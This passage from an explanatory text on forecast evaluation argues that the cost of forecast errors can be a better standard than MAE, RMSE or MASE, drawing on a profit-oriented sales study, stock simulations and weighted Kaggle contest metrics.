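All these measures are proxies for the harm that a wrong forecast does. Where someone can estimate this harm, it is a better standard than any of them, and it can change which method wins. On series B, Q has the lower MAE, RMSE and sMAPE. Suppose the product is fresh food, where each unsold unit is thrown away at a cost of $1 and each missing unit costs $5 in lost profit. Over the four steps, a shop that stocks P's forecasts has 25 units too many and 5 too few, which costs $50. With Q's forecasts, it has 10 too many and 10 too few, which costs $60. P is cheaper whenever a missing unit costs more than three times as much as an unsold one.

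Van Calster, Van den Bossche and colleagues (2020), in *Profit-oriented sales forecasting*, applied this idea to 35 monthly sales series. Twenty came from the Coca-Cola Company and covered two product categories in ten countries. The others were public data on products such as beer, wine, petrol and cars. Their expected profit measure depends on sales volume and percentage error, and a business expert can set different penalties for over- and under-forecasts. They used it to choose the models' inputs and settings as well as to compare the finished forecasts.

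Simple seasonal methods consistently did best, but choosing a model by expected profit could give a different result from choosing by accuracy. The study calculated profits with a formula rather than taking them from the company's accounts, so it does not show that anyone earned more. The formula also divides by actual sales, which is safe for these series because they cover whole product categories, but would fail for a slow-selling product.

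For slow-selling products, a stock simulation is a better guide. *Foundation or Formula?* reports periods in stock for its intermittent process, scaled by average demand, with large negative values indicating persistent shortages. Always forecasting zero had the lowest MASE but scored between −91 and −81. TimesFM-3's median forecasts scored between −81 and −74. The plain average of past demand scored between −13 and −3, although its MASE was about a third higher than the zero forecast's.

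Some forecasting contests have weighted the errors in an ordinary measure to roughly reflect their cost. Hewamalage and colleagues describe two on Kaggle. One, on Walmart's store sales, weighted errors in holiday weeks five times as heavily as others. The other, for a grocery chain, gave perishable goods a weight of 1.25 instead of 1. Hewamalage and colleagues also describe a measure by Wong, which is the share of forecasts whose error exceeds a chosen margin, such as the point at which a planner would have to act. With a margin of 12 units on series B, that share is 25% for P and zero for Q.

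The consequences of a forecast error depend on who uses the forecast. A bakery and a hospital pharmacy could use the same sales forecasts, but the bakery loses money on leftovers, while the pharmacy must not run out. Researchers who publish a general comparison do not know who will use it, so they still need standard error measures. If they also publish the forecasts and actual values, users can weight the errors by how much each kind matters to them.
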